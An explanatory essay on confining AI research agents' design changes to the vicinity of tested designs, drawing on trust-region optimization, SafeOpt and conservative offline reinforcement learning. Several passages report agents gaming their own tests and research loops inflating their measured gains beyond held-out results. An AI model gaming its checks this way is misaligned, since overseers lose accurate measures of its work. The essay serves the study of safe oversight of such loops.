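# Limiting AI-proposed changes to AI systems to the vicinity of tested designs

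## What the strategy is and how it would work

Software agents built on language models now do part of the work of designing new AI systems. Such an agent proposes a change to a system, runs an experiment to test it, reads the result and decides what to try next. One strategy for keeping this process safe is to let the agent adopt only changes that stay close to systems developers have already built and tested, and to widen the permitted range as further tests succeed. The idea is based on two mathematical methods. Trust-region optimization limits each step of a numerical search to the area where its predictions have been accurate. Conservative offline reinforcement learning scores each option by a pessimistic estimate of its value, which is lower still where data are scarce.

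### The research loop

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the basic loop, in which a person gives an agent a frozen dataset, a frozen metric and one editable file, and tells it to keep only the changes that improve the score. The pattern is named after autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. According to the website Garry's List, the system consists of three files. The first prepares the data and never changes. The second, about 630 lines long, defines and trains a small language model, and the agent may edit it freely. The third contains a person's instructions for the agent.

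He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this loop to study it in *Beneath the Diff*. Each training run lasts five minutes. A script then measures the model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it did not train on. If the loss has fallen by more than a noise threshold, the edit stays and the next proposal builds on it. Otherwise the program reverts to the previous version.

Garry's List reproduces a chart by Karpathy that covers 83 experiments. The agent kept the changes from 15 of them. These changes are mostly modest, such as a smaller batch of text per training step, one learning rate raised from 0.004 to 0.008, and a shorter attention window. Fortune (2026) reported a longer run in which the agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements.

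### One cycle under the strategy

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses Karpathy's task with a model of roughly 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The agent may change the model's size, its attention mechanism (the part that lets it draw on earlier words) and its learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). Suppose it may also change the data mix, which the benchmark holds fixed. Together, these choices make up the model's design, meaning its architecture, training data, training method, settings and scale. A tested design is one that someone has built and that has passed a stated set of performance and safety tests.

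To apply the strategy, a developer needs a distance measure, a rule that gives the distance between any two designs. A deliberately crude measure might count one unit for doubling or halving the learning rate or the model's size, one unit for moving ten percentage points of the training data from one source to another, and five units for replacing the attention mechanism. The developer also sets a radius, here two units, which is the largest permitted distance between a proposal and the nearest tested design. The designs within that distance form the trust region, where the developer takes the existing test results to be informative. A change that leaves the region in one step is called a jump.

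| Proposed change to the starting design | Distance | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Double the learning rate | 1 | Train and test |
| Move 20 points of data from web text to code | 2 | Train and test |
| Double the size and move 20 points of data | 3 | Refuse |
| Replace attention with a different mechanism | 5 | Refuse |

Each cycle starts from the list of tested designs and their results. The agent submits a proposal, and a program that the agent cannot edit computes its distance from the nearest design on the list. If that distance exceeds the radius, the program refuses the proposal. The agent can still split a refused proposal into smaller steps. For example, if the proposal would double the model's size and shift its data, the agent can propose the doubling first. If the larger model passes its tests, adding the data shift is a change of only two units from that model.

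A proposal inside the trust region is trained and then goes through the acceptance gate, the test that decides whether it replaces the current design. The gate might require a lower loss and a pass on every safety test. A design that passes joins the list, and the trust region expands to include the area around it.

Changing the radius is a separate decision. If the last ten results came out close to what the developer predicted, the radius might go from two to three. After a bad surprise, it might drop to one. Even with a fixed radius, the agent's designs can end up far from the original tested design. Five accepted doublings turn a 50-million-parameter model into one with 1.6 billion, with no step larger than one unit. The total distance from the original design, five units here, is the drift.

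### Why nearness should matter

The strategy relies on the claim that testing a design gives more information about similar designs than about dissimilar ones. A predictor is usually less accurate on cases unlike those it was fitted to, and its error on those cases is called extrapolation error. If the claim holds, small changes to a tested design should have fewer unexpected effects than large ones.

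Developers would depend less on nearby cases if they could explain why designs work. If engineers knew why one attention mechanism beats another, they could work out what a quite different mechanism would do without having built anything like it. The loop keeps a change because the loss fell, without explaining why, and it can accumulate 20 such changes in two days. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hyperagents* that self-modifying systems could change far faster than people can audit them. When nobody can explain why a design works, developers have to rely mostly on the record of similar designs.

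There is some direct evidence that similar cases help. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) examined public logs of research loops and found that 70% of changes in the first two iterations were helpful, against 43% from the sixth iteration on. Agents also became much worse late in the loop at judging, before a training run, whether a change would work. When Ji and Ding gave the agent a focused memory of similar past attempts and their outcomes, its accuracy rose to 83.5% on the late cases it was willing to judge. This is roughly what the claim predicts, but the judgments were about training scores, not safety, and the study doesn't show how quickly a past result becomes less useful as designs become less similar.

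Small changes also make failures easier to trace. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent bundles many unrelated edits into one candidate, it is hard to tell which of them affected the score.

Smaller changes at best tend to bring fewer surprises, and only to the extent that the distance measure tracks whatever causes the surprises. Raising a learning rate changes a single number, yet past some value it makes training fail completely. Shifting the data mix by one percentage point could bring in the texts that teach a model a dangerous skill.

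### Experiments, adoption and large-scale use

The limit could apply to the experiments an agent may run, the designs it may adopt, or the designs a developer may use at large scale. Karpathy's project included all three stages. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which Karpathy then applied to a larger model. Fortune reports that this cut the training time by 11%.

The strictest version, used in the cycle above, restricts which experiments can be run. For a model that trains in five minutes, this probably adds little safety, because the model is too weak to do much harm, and it keeps the developer from learning about distant designs. The restriction becomes more worthwhile at larger scales, because a training run that produces a very capable system has already created what the developer was worried about.

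If the limit applies only to adoption, the agent can try any design, but only designs close to tested ones can become the base for later work. Existing loops already have a step where this rule could apply. In *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), every candidate in a round branches from the same current best model, and that model changes only after all the round's trials have finished, so the rule has to cover only that one decision. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that edit their own code. The system deploys a version of the agent only if it passes a strict statistical test, but it keeps a good solution to the current task even if the version that wrote it failed the test.

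A limit on adoption needs an extra rule for distant designs that the agent has already trained and tested, such as a longer set of tests they must pass before joining the list of tested designs. Without such a rule, a design that passed the usual tests would itself count as a tested design, at distance zero from itself, and the limit would not rule out any design that had passed. Distance still matters after testing because the tests cover only some behaviours. For the rest, the developer relies on the new design's resemblance to one with a longer record.

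The limit would prevent the most harm in large-scale use, but developers could also most easily overlook it there. Size is part of the design, so applying 20 changes from a small model to a large one is a move away from what anyone has tested, and possibly a jump. Karpathy's 11% speedup shows that a gain in speed carried over to the larger model, but it isn't evidence about how that model behaves.

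### How current systems restrict their own edits

Developers of self-improving agents already limit what their agents may change, but these limits mostly apply to the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a trained model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) distinguishes harness changes from changes to the model's parameters, and describes harness changes as typically faster and easier to reverse. Another survey, *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang et al., 2026), distinguishes limits on which updates are allowed from rules for which updates the system keeps. The trust region is a limit on allowed updates, and the acceptance gate is a rule for which ones to keep.

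Some systems prevent agents from changing certain parts. The agents in *Hyperagents* can rewrite even the code that generates their improvements, but Zhang and colleagues keep the evaluator, the task data and the underlying model fixed, partly so that an agent cannot game its own tests. *PACE* (2026) blocks edits to the functions that call the language model and allows other changes in stages. An agent can change its prompts within a fixed template. It can write free-form code only once prompt changes have stopped helping, and that code must beat the current version by a set margin.

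Other systems cap the size of an edit. *SkillOpt* (2026) ranks the proposed edits to an agent's written instructions and applies only the top few, on the grounds that unbounded rewrites can erase useful rules or overfit to one failure. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) allows two edit operations per problem. *DUET* (2026) lowers the limit from four edits to two over a run. It retries an oversized revision once and keeps the current version if the result is still more than twice the limit.

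Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, capped how many lines of code an agent could add to its harness in each iteration, which is close to a literal limit on distance from a tested design. The agent began with a 49-line harness and could add at most 500 lines in the first iteration, and the cap fell to 100 by the fifth. In an earlier run without a cap, the code had grown to 1,210 lines. This comparison overstates the cap's effect, because the uncapped run used a higher reasoning effort and the same model stayed well under the limit in the capped run.

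A limit on edit size gives little protection without a good test for accepting edits, as the result for a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, shows. All its edits fitted the budget, yet its final harness scored 9.2 points lower than the one it started with. Xu's checks covered the size of an edit and whether the code ran, but not whether scores improved, so edits that made the harness worse could be accepted. The first edit also added 130 lines to a 49-line program, which is small only if the cap is an absolute number rather than a share of the program's length.

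The best evidence that limits help comes from Xia and colleagues, who limited both which changes could be proposed and which were accepted. Their agent averaged 43.6 on three benchmarks not used to select it, compared with 39.7 for the version it started from. The average was 41.9 without the proposal limits, 41.0 without the acceptance limits, and 40.3 without either. The version without either scored highest on the tasks used for selection, so it had mostly overfit to those tasks. These results are about overfitting, not harm. The experiment also removed the cap on edits together with other rules about proposals, so the cap's own effect is unknown.

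These systems limit changes by counting edits or lines, and where the limit varies, it usually shrinks on a preset schedule. The strategy would instead widen the permitted range in response to successful tests. It would also apply to the training of new models, where a mistake is harder to undo than a bad prompt.

### What the strategy depends on

It is unclear whether anyone can measure distance between designs in a way that matters. The five units assigned to a new attention mechanism in the example above are arbitrary. An alternative is to compare behaviour by giving two models the same texts and computing the KL divergence between their predictions of the next word. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. But this comparison requires a trained model, so it can help decide whether to adopt a design but not whether to run the experiment.

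The tests may also not catch harm. He et al. found that by iteration 300, the gains measured inside their loops were 2.0 to 2.6 times the gains on separate evaluations, even as the agents' proposals narrowed to a few recurring kinds of change. Sticking to familiar edits therefore did not prevent the loops from inflating their own metric, and a safety test inside the gate would be under the same optimization pressure.

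The combined effect of small steps also has to be safe. Each of the five doublings in the example can pass its test even if together they move the model far from the design that developers studied most closely.

Finally, developers would have to accept the limit's drawbacks, which depend heavily on what they want from their agents. He and colleagues report that the language models in their loops strongly favour edits to learning rates and other optimizer settings, and a developer content with those would seldom run into the limit. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), by contrast, instructs its agent to build a new model from scratch or substantially modify an old one, rather than merely change a known model's settings. Under the limit, a developer who works that way would give up much of what the agent is for, possibly while faster rivals work without it.

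## Trust-region optimization: how a safe step size is set

A developer who follows the strategy has to pick a radius, and the two units in the example above were a guess. Trust-region optimization methods set such a number from evidence. The original methods do this for numerical searches. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, a later version limits how much the agent's behaviour can change in one update. SafeOpt, a method from 2015, comes closest to the strategy, because it tries a point only if results from nearby points imply that it is safe.

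### The ratio test

Suppose an engineer wants to lower a model's loss by changing one setting, x. Measuring the loss at every value of x would take too long. Instead the engineer measures the loss at the current value, works out how steeply it is changing there, and fits a simple curve, usually a quadratic. Close to the current x, the curve is a good substitute for the true loss. Further away it may be badly wrong. One iteration of the classical method goes like this:

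1. Fit the curve at the current point.
2. Find the point within the radius where the curve predicts the lowest loss.
3. Measure the true loss at that point, and divide the actual improvement by the predicted improvement.
4. Move to the new point if the ratio is high enough (in the simplest version, above zero). Otherwise stay put.
5. Shrink the radius if the ratio is below 1/4. Widen it if the ratio is above 3/4 and the step went all the way to the edge of the region. Otherwise leave it alone.

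The cut-offs of 1/4 and 3/4 are standard textbook values. A common choice is to divide the radius by four after a poor prediction and double it after a good one.

Suppose the true loss is x⁴ − 2x² + 3, a formula the engineer doesn't know. The search starts at x = 0.5 with a radius of 1. The loss there is 2.563, and the fitted curve predicts that a step of length s gives a loss of 2.563 − 1.5s − 0.5s². The predicted loss keeps falling as s grows, so the best permitted step is the longest one, to x = 1.5. The curve predicts a loss of 0.563 there, an improvement of 2. The measured loss is 3.563, 1 worse than at the start, so the ratio of actual to predicted improvement is −0.5. The engineer therefore stays at 0.5 and cuts the radius to 0.25.

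In the second iteration the curve is the same, but the longest permitted step now leads to x = 0.75. The predicted improvement is 0.406 and the actual improvement is 0.371, a ratio of 0.91, so the engineer accepts the step and doubles the radius to 0.5. The new radius is too large, because the next step goes to about x = 1.23, where the loss is higher than at 0.75. The engineer rejects that step and shrinks the radius again.

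The ratio measures how accurate the prediction was, so a step that improves the loss by 0.1 when the curve predicted 1 still shrinks the radius. This suits the strategy, since the developer wants to know how far existing results can be trusted. But the rule doesn't penalize steps that do much better than predicted. A step that gains three times what the curve predicted has a ratio of 3, so the radius grows even though the prediction was badly wrong. An engineer minimizing a loss can welcome this, but a developer worried about unexpected capabilities should treat it as a reason to shrink the region. The strategy would therefore also need an upper cut-off on the ratio.

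The classical method also detects a bad step only after taking it. In the example, the engineer made one measurement and went back to x = 0.5 with no lasting harm. A developer can do the same with a small model, but rejecting a very capable model after training it is too late. The test also checks only the loss, so if the move to x = 0.75 had made the model more willing to help with a cyberattack, the ratio would still have been 0.91.

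### Conservative policy iteration

The argument that small steps are safer can be stated precisely in reinforcement learning. A policy gives the probability that an agent takes each action in each situation. The policy's return is the total reward the agent collects, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ once for each step of delay. When γ is 0.99, rewards over roughly the next hundred steps make up most of the total.

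A developer usually estimates the value of actions from data that the current policy produced, then looks for a better policy. The obvious update is to switch to the action with the highest estimated value in each situation. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) points out that the guarantee for this update is weak. If the value estimates are off by at most ε, performance can fall by up to 2γε/(1 − γ). On a scale where values run from 0 to 1, with γ = 0.99 and an error of only 0.01, this bound is 1.98, which allows a fall from the best possible policy to the worst.

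In their alternative, conservative policy iteration, the agent follows the proposed policy with probability α in each situation and the current policy otherwise. Let A be the proposed policy's average advantage, which is how much better its actions are than the current policy's, averaged over the situations the current policy encounters. Let R be the largest possible reward. Kakade and Langford proved that if A is positive, setting α to (1 − γ)A/4R guarantees an improvement of at least A²/8R. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and A = 0.1, α is 0.00025, so the agent would follow the proposed policy in one decision out of 4,000, for a guaranteed improvement of at least 0.00125.

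This works because data from the old policy accurately show what happens the first time the agent departs from it. After that, the agent may be in situations that the old policy rarely reached, where the data are a poor guide to the effects of a second departure. The chance of one departure is proportional to α and the chance of two is proportional to α², so halving α halves the expected gain but cuts the error to a quarter. For a small enough α, the gain must therefore exceed the error.

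This is probably the closest thing in this literature to a proof that small changes are safer, but it depends on an unusual kind of small change, in which the mixed policy behaves exactly like the old one in 3,999 decisions out of 4,000. A developer can't replace 0.025% of an attention mechanism. They could limit the harm from using a new model by sending it only one request in 4,000, but they would have to build the whole model first.

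The guarantee can fail even within reinforcement learning. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that existing versions of the method lose their step-by-step guarantee under function approximation. Nearly all modern systems use function approximation, which means estimating values with something like a neural network instead of storing one value per situation.

### Trust region policy optimization

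Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result from mixtures to policies of any kind. In place of α they used a distance between the old and new policies. Their bound is:

true return ≥ surrogate − C × maximum KL divergence, where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

The surrogate estimates the new policy's return but ignores how the new policy changes which situations the agent gets into. The KL divergence measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in a given situation, and the maximum is its value in the situation where they differ most. Here ε is the size of the largest advantage, positive or negative, that any action has in any situation.

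If γ is 0.99 and ε is 1, C is 39,600. When the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.1, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the maximum KL divergence is below 0.1/39,600, or about 0.0000025. For a policy that picks between two actions with equal probability, this allows the probability of one action to shift from 50% to about 50.1%. The limit is this strict mostly because of the discount factor, since an early departure can affect everything that follows. With γ = 0.9, C would be only 360.

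Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that steps this small are useless in practice, so they replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, 0.01 in all their experiments. This is about 4,000 times the guaranteed value above and allows a shift from 50% to about 57%. With this limit, simulated robots learned to swim, hop and walk, whereas a similar method with a fixed penalty failed to produce hopping or walking gaits that moved forward. So a limit on step size can work well even when it is too loose for the theorem to guarantee improvement. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later gave a weaker guarantee, that a step of this kind can make the policy worse by no more than an amount that depends on the limit.

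A second departure from the theory, which matters more for safety, is that Schulman and colleagues limited the average KL divergence instead of the maximum, because limiting the maximum would mean enforcing a separate constraint in every situation. The average can stay small even if the policy changes drastically in rare situations. Suppose the new policy is identical to the old one in 99.9% of the situations it encounters, and has a KL divergence of 10 in the rest. The average is 0.01, so the update is within the limit. But in the remaining 0.1% of situations, an action that the old policy always took could now have a probability of about 1 in 20,000. The experiments suggested that limiting the average and limiting the maximum have similar effects, but the comparison was feasible only on balancing a pole on a cart, a standard problem that a policy with six parameters can solve.

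Developers now train language models with methods derived from this one. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from essentially the same bound, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) again replaces the worst-case maximum with an average, for the same practical reason. These methods limit how far one training step moves a model's behaviour, but many small steps can add up to a very different model. They also don't limit how far a new design is from an old one.

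I think the 4,000-fold gap is the most important lesson here for the strategy.

A developer who took the radius from a proven bound would make almost no progress. Setting it from experience can allow progress, but that experience has to include the kind of failure the developer is worried about, and when an update went wrong for Schulman and colleagues, the result was a simulated robot falling over.

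### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) started from a medical problem. Electrical stimulation can help patients recover from spinal cord injuries, but some stimulation patterns are painful, and nobody knows in advance which ones. A careful therapist would begin with patterns known to be safe and try similar ones, and the paper's algorithm, SafeOpt, turns this approach into a rule.

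The user gives SafeOpt a safety threshold, at least one point already known to be safe, a distance measure, and a Lipschitz constant L, which is the most the safety score can change per unit of distance. SafeOpt keeps a low estimate of the score at each tested point. It admits a new point at distance d from a tested one if the tested point's low estimate minus L times d is at or above the threshold.

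If a tested design has a low estimate of 0.94, the threshold is 0.90 and L is assumed to be 0.2, a design at distance d qualifies when 0.94 − 0.2d is at least 0.90. This gives a radius of 0.2. If the true L is 1, the score at that radius could be as low as 0.74, and the radius should have been 0.04.

Under this rule, the radius depends on how safe the tested design is. With the same L, a design with a low estimate of 0.91 gets a radius of 0.05, and one at exactly 0.90 gets a radius of zero. The simple version of the strategy allows two units around every tested design, regardless of how far its low estimate is above 0.90. With SafeOpt, more testing can also increase the radius without any change to the design. If the estimate of 0.94 came from an average score of 0.97 minus 0.03 for uncertainty, and repeated tests cut the uncertainty to 0.01, the low estimate would rise to 0.96 and the radius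 to 0.3.

SafeOpt chooses its next test using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score at untested points and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Among the admitted points, it considers only those that might be the best or might allow it to admit new points, and it tests the most uncertain of these. The admitted set can stay the same for many rounds, until there is enough evidence to expand it. If a region of unsafe points is too wide to step across, SafeOpt never reaches the points beyond it, so it finds the best reachable point, which may not be the best overall.

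Sui and colleagues proved that, if the assumptions hold, every point SafeOpt tests is safe with a probability the user sets in advance. They tried it on recorded data, including film ratings and rats' muscle responses to 351 spinal stimulations, and it very rarely chose an unsafe option. For one viewer who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, SafeOpt's first four suggestions were all above the threshold, while a standard optimizer with no safety rule suggested at least one film below it in its first four.

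An AI developer would have several safety tests. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended SafeOpt to handle multiple safety constraints in robotics. Each new point must satisfy every constraint, so the test with the smallest margin relative to its Lipschitz constant L limits how far the developer can move from a tested design.

### Where the safety guarantee fails

L is hard to choose. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes it as a safety-critical setting that users typically don't know, and adds that a worst-case value is usually so large that the safe set can't expand. Estimating L from data doesn't solve the problem. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) points out that the estimate requires tests, and those tests already have to be safe.

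Some versions do without L. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) allows a point if the Gaussian process predicts with high confidence that it is safe. But the process has its own smoothness settings, so the user still has to assume how smooth the function is, though less visibly.

The low estimates can be wrong too. In theory, SafeOpt calculates how wide its uncertainty ranges must be for the guarantee to hold. These ranges are often so wide that the search can't move, so programmers use a rule of thumb instead, such as two, three or four standard deviations. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation that had used the theoretical ranges. Schulman and colleagues did much the same with C, but SafeOpt's whole purpose is to avoid unsafe trials.

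To see whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function. In 2,862 of the runs, it tested at least one unsafe point. They had measured the function's steepest slope and set L 10% above it, so a bad choice of L can't explain the failures. The safety threshold was close to the function's average value, so many points were unsafe, and the failure rate would differ for other functions. Still, the theorem alone would have led a developer to expect almost no violations.

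### A test on a particle accelerator

In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) used a variant of SafeOpt on real machines at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. One was a proton accelerator where bad settings can let particles escape from the beam and damage the equipment. They tracked 224 safety signals, and the main version of their method also limited each step to 10% of the allowed range. That version is fairly similar to the strategy because it uses both a safety estimate and a cap on distance.

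In the first experiment they ran the beam at low intensity and tuned five magnets. Two methods without safety constraints each triggered the machine's automatic shutdown, after 12 and 19 steps. The safe versions didn't trigger it. The second experiment used full intensity and 16 magnets:

| Method | Limits | Result at full intensity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A-LineBO-loc, which follows the predicted direction of improvement | Safety estimate and step limit | Two runs, no shutdowns |
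| C-LineBO-loc, which changes one magnet at a time | Safety estimate and step limit | One shutdown, run stopped after 110 steps |
| CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary search | None | One shutdown, run stopped after 50 steps |

One of the three full-intensity runs with safety limits ended in a shutdown. Three runs are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but the shutdown shows that small steps and a safety estimate together didn't prevent every violation. Kirschner and colleagues suspect their setup was at fault. In this experiment they had merged the 224 signals into one and left no safety margin, so either the model was wrong or noise pushed a signal over its limit. They recommend a larger margin and less optimistic assumptions about smoothness.

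The versions with a step limit reached results as good as those without one. At low intensity, the search took about 1.5 times as long without the limit, because the accelerator needed more time to settle after large changes. This time saving comes from how accelerators work, and there's no particular reason to expect it with AI designs.

When the method made a mistake, a separate protection system stopped the beam before serious damage could occur. AI developers would want a similar backup, such as isolating a newly trained model until it has passed its tests, because the step rule will sometimes be wrong.

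*Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics* (2023) explains that most violations happen early in a search, when there are too few observations to model the constraints accurately. Kirschner and colleagues show the same problem in a simulation where they assumed too much smoothness. After a single measurement, the predicted safe region was already too wide, and the method went on to test an unsafe point. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also mentions safety violations that researchers traced to wrongly chosen model settings. For AI designs, this suggests starting with a smaller radius than the developer's best guess, especially for untried kinds of change.

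### Trust regions with unknown constraints

Other methods keep the adjustable radius but don't require every trial to be safe. They build on TuRBO, introduced in *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (2019). TuRBO searches within a box around the best point found so far. The box grows after several successes in a row and halves after several failures. *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) describes the aim as making the search manageable when many settings are tuned at once.

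In TuRBO, a trial succeeds if it beats the previous best, whether or not anyone predicted it. The classical ratio test instead measures how accurate the prediction was. The strategy's instruction to widen the range "as tests succeed" could mean either. If ten designs in a row passed their safety tests but their scores bore no relation to what the developer expected, TuRBO's rule would widen the region, while the ratio test, applied to those scores, would not. The ratio test is the better model for the strategy, because a larger radius relies on predictions about untested designs.

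When a TuRBO box shrinks below a minimum size, the method abandons it and starts another. That makes sense for a stuck search, but under the strategy of staying near tested designs, restarting far from them would be a jump.

*Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization* (Ascia, Raponi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to problems where the constraints are unknown until someone runs a trial, such as tuning a machine-learning model under limits on memory or energy use. The paper's method, FuRBO, scatters untested points around the best trial so far and predicts which of them satisfy the constraints. It then draws a box around the most promising 10% and runs its next trials there. The radius for scattering the points doubles after two successes and halves after three failures. This radius starts large enough to cover the whole search space, whereas a developer limiting AI-proposed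 changes to the vicinity of tested designs would start with a small one.

FuRBO did best where acceptable solutions were rare. With 40 settings and 39 constraints, it found acceptable solutions to nearly all the benchmark problems, while the older method it builds on consistently failed. With 69 or more constraints, both methods did badly, even with 1,200 trials per problem. An AI design can easily have 40 adjustable settings, and few developers could afford 1,200 large training runs.

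All of these searches run trials that break the constraints, and only the final answer has to satisfy them. *Trust Region Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Penalized Constraint Handling* (2026) adds a large penalty to the score of any point that violates a constraint. This steers later trials away from similar points, but only after the violation has happened. The approach would suit a version of the strategy that limits only which designs the agent adopts. Limiting which experiments the agent runs requires a rule like SafeOpt's, which checks each trial before it is run.

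### Checking the assumed slope

A developer could combine SafeOpt's rule with the ratio test by comparing each new safety score with the lowest score the rule allowed for. In the earlier example, the tested design scored 0.94. If L is 0.2 and measurement error is ignored, a new design at distance 0.1 should score at least 0.92. If it scores 0.91, it still passes the threshold of 0.90, so a simple pass-or-fail test would count it as a success. But the score fell by 0.03 over a distance of 0.1, so L must be at least 0.3. The radius around the new design should therefore be at most 0.033, instead of the 0.05 that the old L would give.

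This check would catch an L that is somewhat too low if the tests are precise enough to distinguish 0.91 from 0.92. It wouldn't catch a sudden drop. If the safety score stayed near 0.94 up to a distance of 0.15 and then fell to 0.60, every test before that point would support an L of 0.2 or less, and the rule would allow the step past it. SafeOpt's guarantees all assume that such drops don't occur, and it is an open question whether the safety of AI designs varies smoothly enough to justify that assumption.

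## Conservative offline reinforcement learning: distrust of options without data

The methods in the previous section all learn from new trials. SafeOpt restricts which trials to run, but uses each result to improve the next choice. Offline reinforcement learning produces a policy without new trials, using only a fixed record of what others did and what happened. This suits fields like medicine, where trying things out can hurt people. A developer has much the same problem when a change to an AI system might have effects that nobody can safely test for.

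### Why the highest estimate is often wrong

Suppose a developer must choose between three designs, A, B and C, whose scores lie between 0 and 1. Scores from repeated tests of the same design have a standard deviation of 0.2. The developer has tested A 100 times and B four times. Nobody has tested C, so a neural network fitted to other designs estimates its score.

| Design | Tests | True value | Estimate | Uncertainty | Low estimate |
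| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| B | 4 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| C | 0 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The uncertainty for A and B is two standard errors. For C, it is wide enough to include every score down to zero.

A developer who picks the highest estimate gets C, the worst of the three. Without C on the list, the developer would pick B, which did well in four tests by luck. A developer who ranks by the low estimate, an approach called pessimism, picks A. The drawback is that if C's true value were 0.90, the developer would still pick A and lose 0.20.

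The problem arises even when the estimates are unbiased. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) considers options that are all worth zero. Each option's estimate is right on average, but the highest estimate is too high on average, because choosing the maximum selects the largest upward error. With 100 such options, one trial each and a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average.

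This problem is worse when choices unfold over many steps. To estimate an action's value, a program typically adds the reward to its estimate of the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. If the record contains no example of that next action, the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong, and the program carries the error back into the values of earlier actions. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named this "extrapolation error".

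Experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, showed how badly an agent can do when it learns from data it didn't gather. In one experiment, two agents used the same learning algorithm on the same data at the same time, but only one of them controlled the robot and gathered the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent that learned from a million steps of expert behaviour failed to learn the task, because it overestimated the value of actions the expert never took and soon began to choose them.

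If an agent that can run trials overestimates an unfamiliar action, it tries the action, gets a poor reward and lowers the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the error can even be useful in that case, since it encourages exploration. An agent that learns only from a fixed record can't try the action, so the overestimate goes uncorrected.

### Choosing only among recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), limits the agent to actions that resemble those in the record. In each situation it works like this:

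1. A generative model, trained on the record, produces several actions that someone might plausibly have taken there.
2. A second network adjusts each action by at most a fixed amount, Φ.
3. The agent takes whichever adjusted action has the highest estimated value.

In BCQ, Φ limits how far the policy can adjust a candidate action. BCQ imitates the recorded behavior when it has one candidate and Φ is zero, and becomes ordinary unconstrained learning when it has unlimited candidates and Φ is large. The KL limit in trust region policy optimization also keeps a new policy near an old one, but that method gathers fresh data after each update, so its errors have less time to grow.

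For simple problems with no randomness in how situations follow one another, Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a basic version of this method does at least as well as whoever produced the record. It can do better by joining the good part of one recorded attempt to the good part of another. In their simulated robot tasks, BCQ matched or beat the data-gathering policy every time, and it did far better than an expert whose recorded actions were random 30% of the time. Plain imitation beat BCQ only when the record was clean expert data.

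*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) repeated the comparison on Atari games. The existing methods mostly did worse than the policy that produced the data, and a version of BCQ for games did better than all of them.

### Lowering the values of unrecorded actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves every action available but makes the unfamiliar ones look worse. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the value estimates to minimize

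α × (average estimate for actions the policy favours − average estimate for recorded actions) + ½ × average squared error.

The squared error is the standard term, and it makes the estimates agree with the recorded rewards and next situations. The average over actions the policy favours pushes down the estimates that are currently highest, since overestimates do the most damage there. Subtracting the average over recorded actions pushes their estimates back up, so that they don't lose value too. The number α sets the weight of the two averages relative to the fit to the data.

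For a single decision with a separate stored estimate for each action, each estimate falls by α × (p/q − 1), where p is how often the policy takes the action and q is the action's share of the record. Suppose α is 0.01 and the policy takes each of two actions half the time. If one action makes up 1% of the record and the other 99%, the first action's estimate falls by 0.49 and the second's rises by 0.005.

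When q is zero, the formula divides by zero. Kumar and colleagues assume in their proofs that every action appears in the record at least occasionally. With a neural network, the estimate for an action nobody has ever taken depends on how the network generalizes from recorded actions, and they leave a full analysis of that case to later work. The theory therefore covers rare actions better than entirely new ones, which matter most to a developer worried about jumps.

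Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour where a score of 100 roughly matches an expert:

| Simulated robot and record | Unconstrained | Imitation | BEAR, which restricts actions | CQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-cheetah, random actions | 30.5 | 2.1 | 25.5 | 35.4 |
| Walker, mediocre policy | 0.9 | 6.6 | 33.2 | 79.2 |
| Hopper, mixed policies | 3.5 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 48.6 |
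| Hopper, mediocre and expert | 1.6 | 111.9 | 4.0 | 111.0 |

(They print identical scores for the older methods on two other walker records, which looks like a copying error, so those rows aren't here.)

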